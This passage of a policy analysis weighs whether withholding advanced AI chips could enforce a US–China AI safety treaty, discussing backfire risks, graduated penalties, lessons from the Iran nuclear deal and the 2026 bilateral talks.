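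Bessent also said that China had ordered few H200s because it was trying to build its own supply. A government that turns down chips it is allowed to buy will not worry much about a threat to withhold them. Losing access to the newest chips would matter more, since Tencent said that losing rented computing power would delay its next model. But Washington already bars sales of those chips to China, so it would have to relax the ban before it could threaten to withhold them as a penalty for breaking a treaty.

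Some supporters of denial think that pressure must come before any agreement. The Council on Foreign Relations' *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China* argues that China will not accept an effective agreement while it thinks it can catch up and does not fear reprisal for breaking one. These conditions conflict, because convincing China that it cannot catch up would require strict denial now, which would leave Washington with less to take away after a breach.

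Denial also delays rivals. AI Frontiers' *America First Meets Safety First* accepts that controls on chips and tools have slowed China's progress overall, but says they have only postponed the inevitable. Under a treaty, that delay could still be useful if it gave other countries time to respond to a breach.

But an export ban is too slow for some breaches. The 44,000 hidden H100-equivalents in the earlier factory inspection example could reach the draft treaty's training limit in 16 hours, less than half the time the accused country has to acknowledge a complaint. Refusing to sell the accused country more chips could deter such a run or slow the next one, but stopping one already under way would require someone to switch off the chips.

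The third argument is that access to chips is useful in bargaining. Carnegie Endowment (2024) describes a "strategy of leverage" that uses American AI exports to win concessions, and lists promoters of international safety standards among the strategy's supporters. Paul Scharre's case for keeping China dependent relies on a similar idea.

MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, think tying chip access to safety commitments would spoil the safety talks. They oppose offering China better chips in return for, say, restrictions on its open models, and want each country to share safety methods without making its own conduct depend on the other's. They note that Chris McGuire, a former Biden official who favours much tighter export controls, also wants to keep those controls out of the safety talks. Keeping the two separate makes talks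 easier to start, but it cannot produce an agreed penalty for breaking a promise.

### How denial could backfire

The most familiar objection is that denial encourages the target country to develop a separate supply. MacCarthy even says that export controls only help Beijing's push for self-sufficiency, but this overlooks how the controls on tools and memory have slowed that push. Still, a country that fears a treaty penalty has the same reason to prepare for a cut-off as one that fears containment.

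Belfield admits that a Secure Chips Agreement would encourage smuggling, research into methods that need fewer chips, and home-grown supply chains, but replies that existing controls already have these effects and that a separate supply chain is years or even decades away. That was a reasonable answer in September 2024. Two years later, China still makes far too few advanced chips, but Huawei can already make enough for some of the activities an agreement might forbid. And if existing controls have already given China most of its reasons to build its own supply chain, the agreement will do little extra harm, but the threat of denial will also be weaker.

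A cut-off could also make cheating harder to detect, because the supplier would have no new sales records or cloud bills. The draft treaty's penalties include more monitoring, and its supporters can argue that inspectors would stay, but the offender might expel them. North Korea left the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, tested a bomb in 2006, and has kept its weapons despite UN sanctions.

China may also distrust the motive for an agreement. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* argues that a general concern about the misuse of advanced AI in 2021 and 2022 turned into an effort to slow China. A Chinese official who accepts this history might well see a safety agreement enforced through chips as another form of containment. Belfield answers that the Secure Chips Agreement would at least give China a way out of the controls, which present policy does not. This is an advantage if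 Beijing believes that Washington would honour the agreement.

The penalty would also be one-sided. China cannot cut the United States off from AI chips, so it would need another way to punish an American breach. It could withhold rare earths, a tactic that helped it regain access to chip-design software in 2025. A treaty might be easier to accept if each side could deny the other something important, but both would then have reason to find other suppliers.

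### Designs that might limit the damage

Negotiators could limit the penalty to a small class of goods. Belfield would apply it only to large quantities of the best AI chips and the most advanced equipment for making them. A 2024 estimate put such chips at less than 1% of all chips with process nodes below 7 nanometres, and about one in 400,000 of all chips. A treaty this narrow would give makers of phones and cars little reason to change suppliers. It would not reassure Chinese AI developers much, since they need the chips that the penalty would cover.

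A gradual penalty would leave an offender with something to lose. In the example above, a country that depends on foreigners for 70 units might lose a quarter of them, or 17.5 units, for a first breach. It would still have 52.5 at stake if it continued. A complete cut-off would leave nothing more to withhold. Similarly, the draft treaty's council could order more monitoring before calling for sanctions. Small penalties suit late declarations and missing records better than a secret attempt to build superintelligence, where waiting for a second breach could be disastrous.

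Choosing who decides that a breach has happened is much harder. If Washington decides alone, Beijing will expect it to find breaches whenever that is convenient. The main chip suppliers in Belfield's agreement are all American partners, so giving them a say would not help much. The draft treaty instead requires its council to agree by consensus before inspectors can visit a suspected site at short notice, so while the United States and China are the only members, each could block an inspection of its own territory.

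The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran had a way around such vetoes. If a party to the deal complained of a serious breach and the dispute went unresolved, UN sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted. A permanent member therefore could not use its veto to protect Iran. An AI agreement could work similarly. Independent inspectors would report the facts, and a modest penalty would follow automatically unless the members voted to stop it. China would probably accept this only if it applied to the United States too.

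Guaranteed restoration of sales may be the most important safeguard and the hardest to provide. Iran got relief from most UN sanctions after accepting limits on its nuclear programme. In 2018 the United States left the deal and restored its own sanctions, although inspectors had reported that Iran was keeping to the limits. Beijing would have to worry that an American promise to restore chip sales might not be kept either. MacCarthy reports that the Senate's version of the annual defence bill would give Congress power over exports of advanced chips. If that became law, a president could not restore sales unless Congress allowed it.

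Enforcement by denial would work better with penalties that a supplier can reverse quickly. An operator can switch rented chips off after a breach and on again when inspectors are satisfied, whereas new deliveries could take months. Access to AI models over the internet is even easier to suspend. In June 2026 a US export-control order led Anthropic to withdraw its Fable 5 model, and MacCarthy and Schonander wrote in mid-July that the government had since lifted the controls on it. The November rule on remote access weakens the threat of switching off rented chips, because China has less to lose if Washington has already taken most of them away.

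The draft treaty raises the possibility of letting the United States and China each permanently shut down the other's chip clusters. The penalty would be mutual and would work on domestically made chips, which avoids two of the main problems with export bans. But a false alarm could destroy a country's AI industry in minutes, and either government might be tempted to use the switch in a war. A temporary shutdown that required approval from both an inspector and a neutral country would be safer, though the chips would still need hardware that nobody has perfected.

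The last safeguard is to agree on monitoring while China still wants foreign computing power. China Focus' *The Window Before the Workarounds* argues that export controls came too late to discipline China's economy, but that AI rules could still work because so few companies train the leading models. Ansari thinks there is a similar but shrinking opportunity in chip manufacturing. The United States could offer access to better chips in return for inspections of Chinese factories as well as imported chips. These inspections would remain useful after China stopped needing American supplies and the threat of withholding them no longer worked.

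China could still take the chips and later expel the inspectors, but by then other countries would have a record of its existing chips and factories, and the expulsion would be a clear warning. Washington could also release the chips in stages, as inspectors gained access to each part of the industry. But China would have more computing power in the meantime, which is a serious objection for anyone who expects the most dangerous systems within a few years.

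### The 2026 talks

None of the agreements reported from the 2026 US–China talks makes access to chips depend on how either country develops AI. In May, Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI guardrails in Beijing but signed nothing (Stan, 2026, *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two*). They did agree to start a dialogue between the two governments. The first session took place in September (Roytburg, 2026, *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*). The same month, the leaders agreed to set up an AI safety channel, which includes a line for reporting incidents (CBS News, 2026, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*).

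These are useful beginnings for any agreement. Officials could use an incident line to ask about a suspicious event before accusing anyone of a breach. To support a penalty, the line would also need a deadline for answers and someone to judge them.

Bessent said Trump and Xi agreed in Shenzhen in November that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. He said competition over AI would not affect this agreement. New American limits on renting chips took effect on 19 November, the day the leaders met, and Washington did not offer to relax its chip controls in return for progress on AI safety.

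Beijing may want a limit on denial more than a treaty enforced by it. Before the May summit, Brookings' *Can the US and China cooperate on AI* suggested that Xi might seek assurance that American controls would not grow into a wider effort to contain China. Washington could offer this in exchange for monitoring, and withdraw it after a proven breach. Trump and Xi were due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December, where Reuters expected tariffs to be on the agenda.
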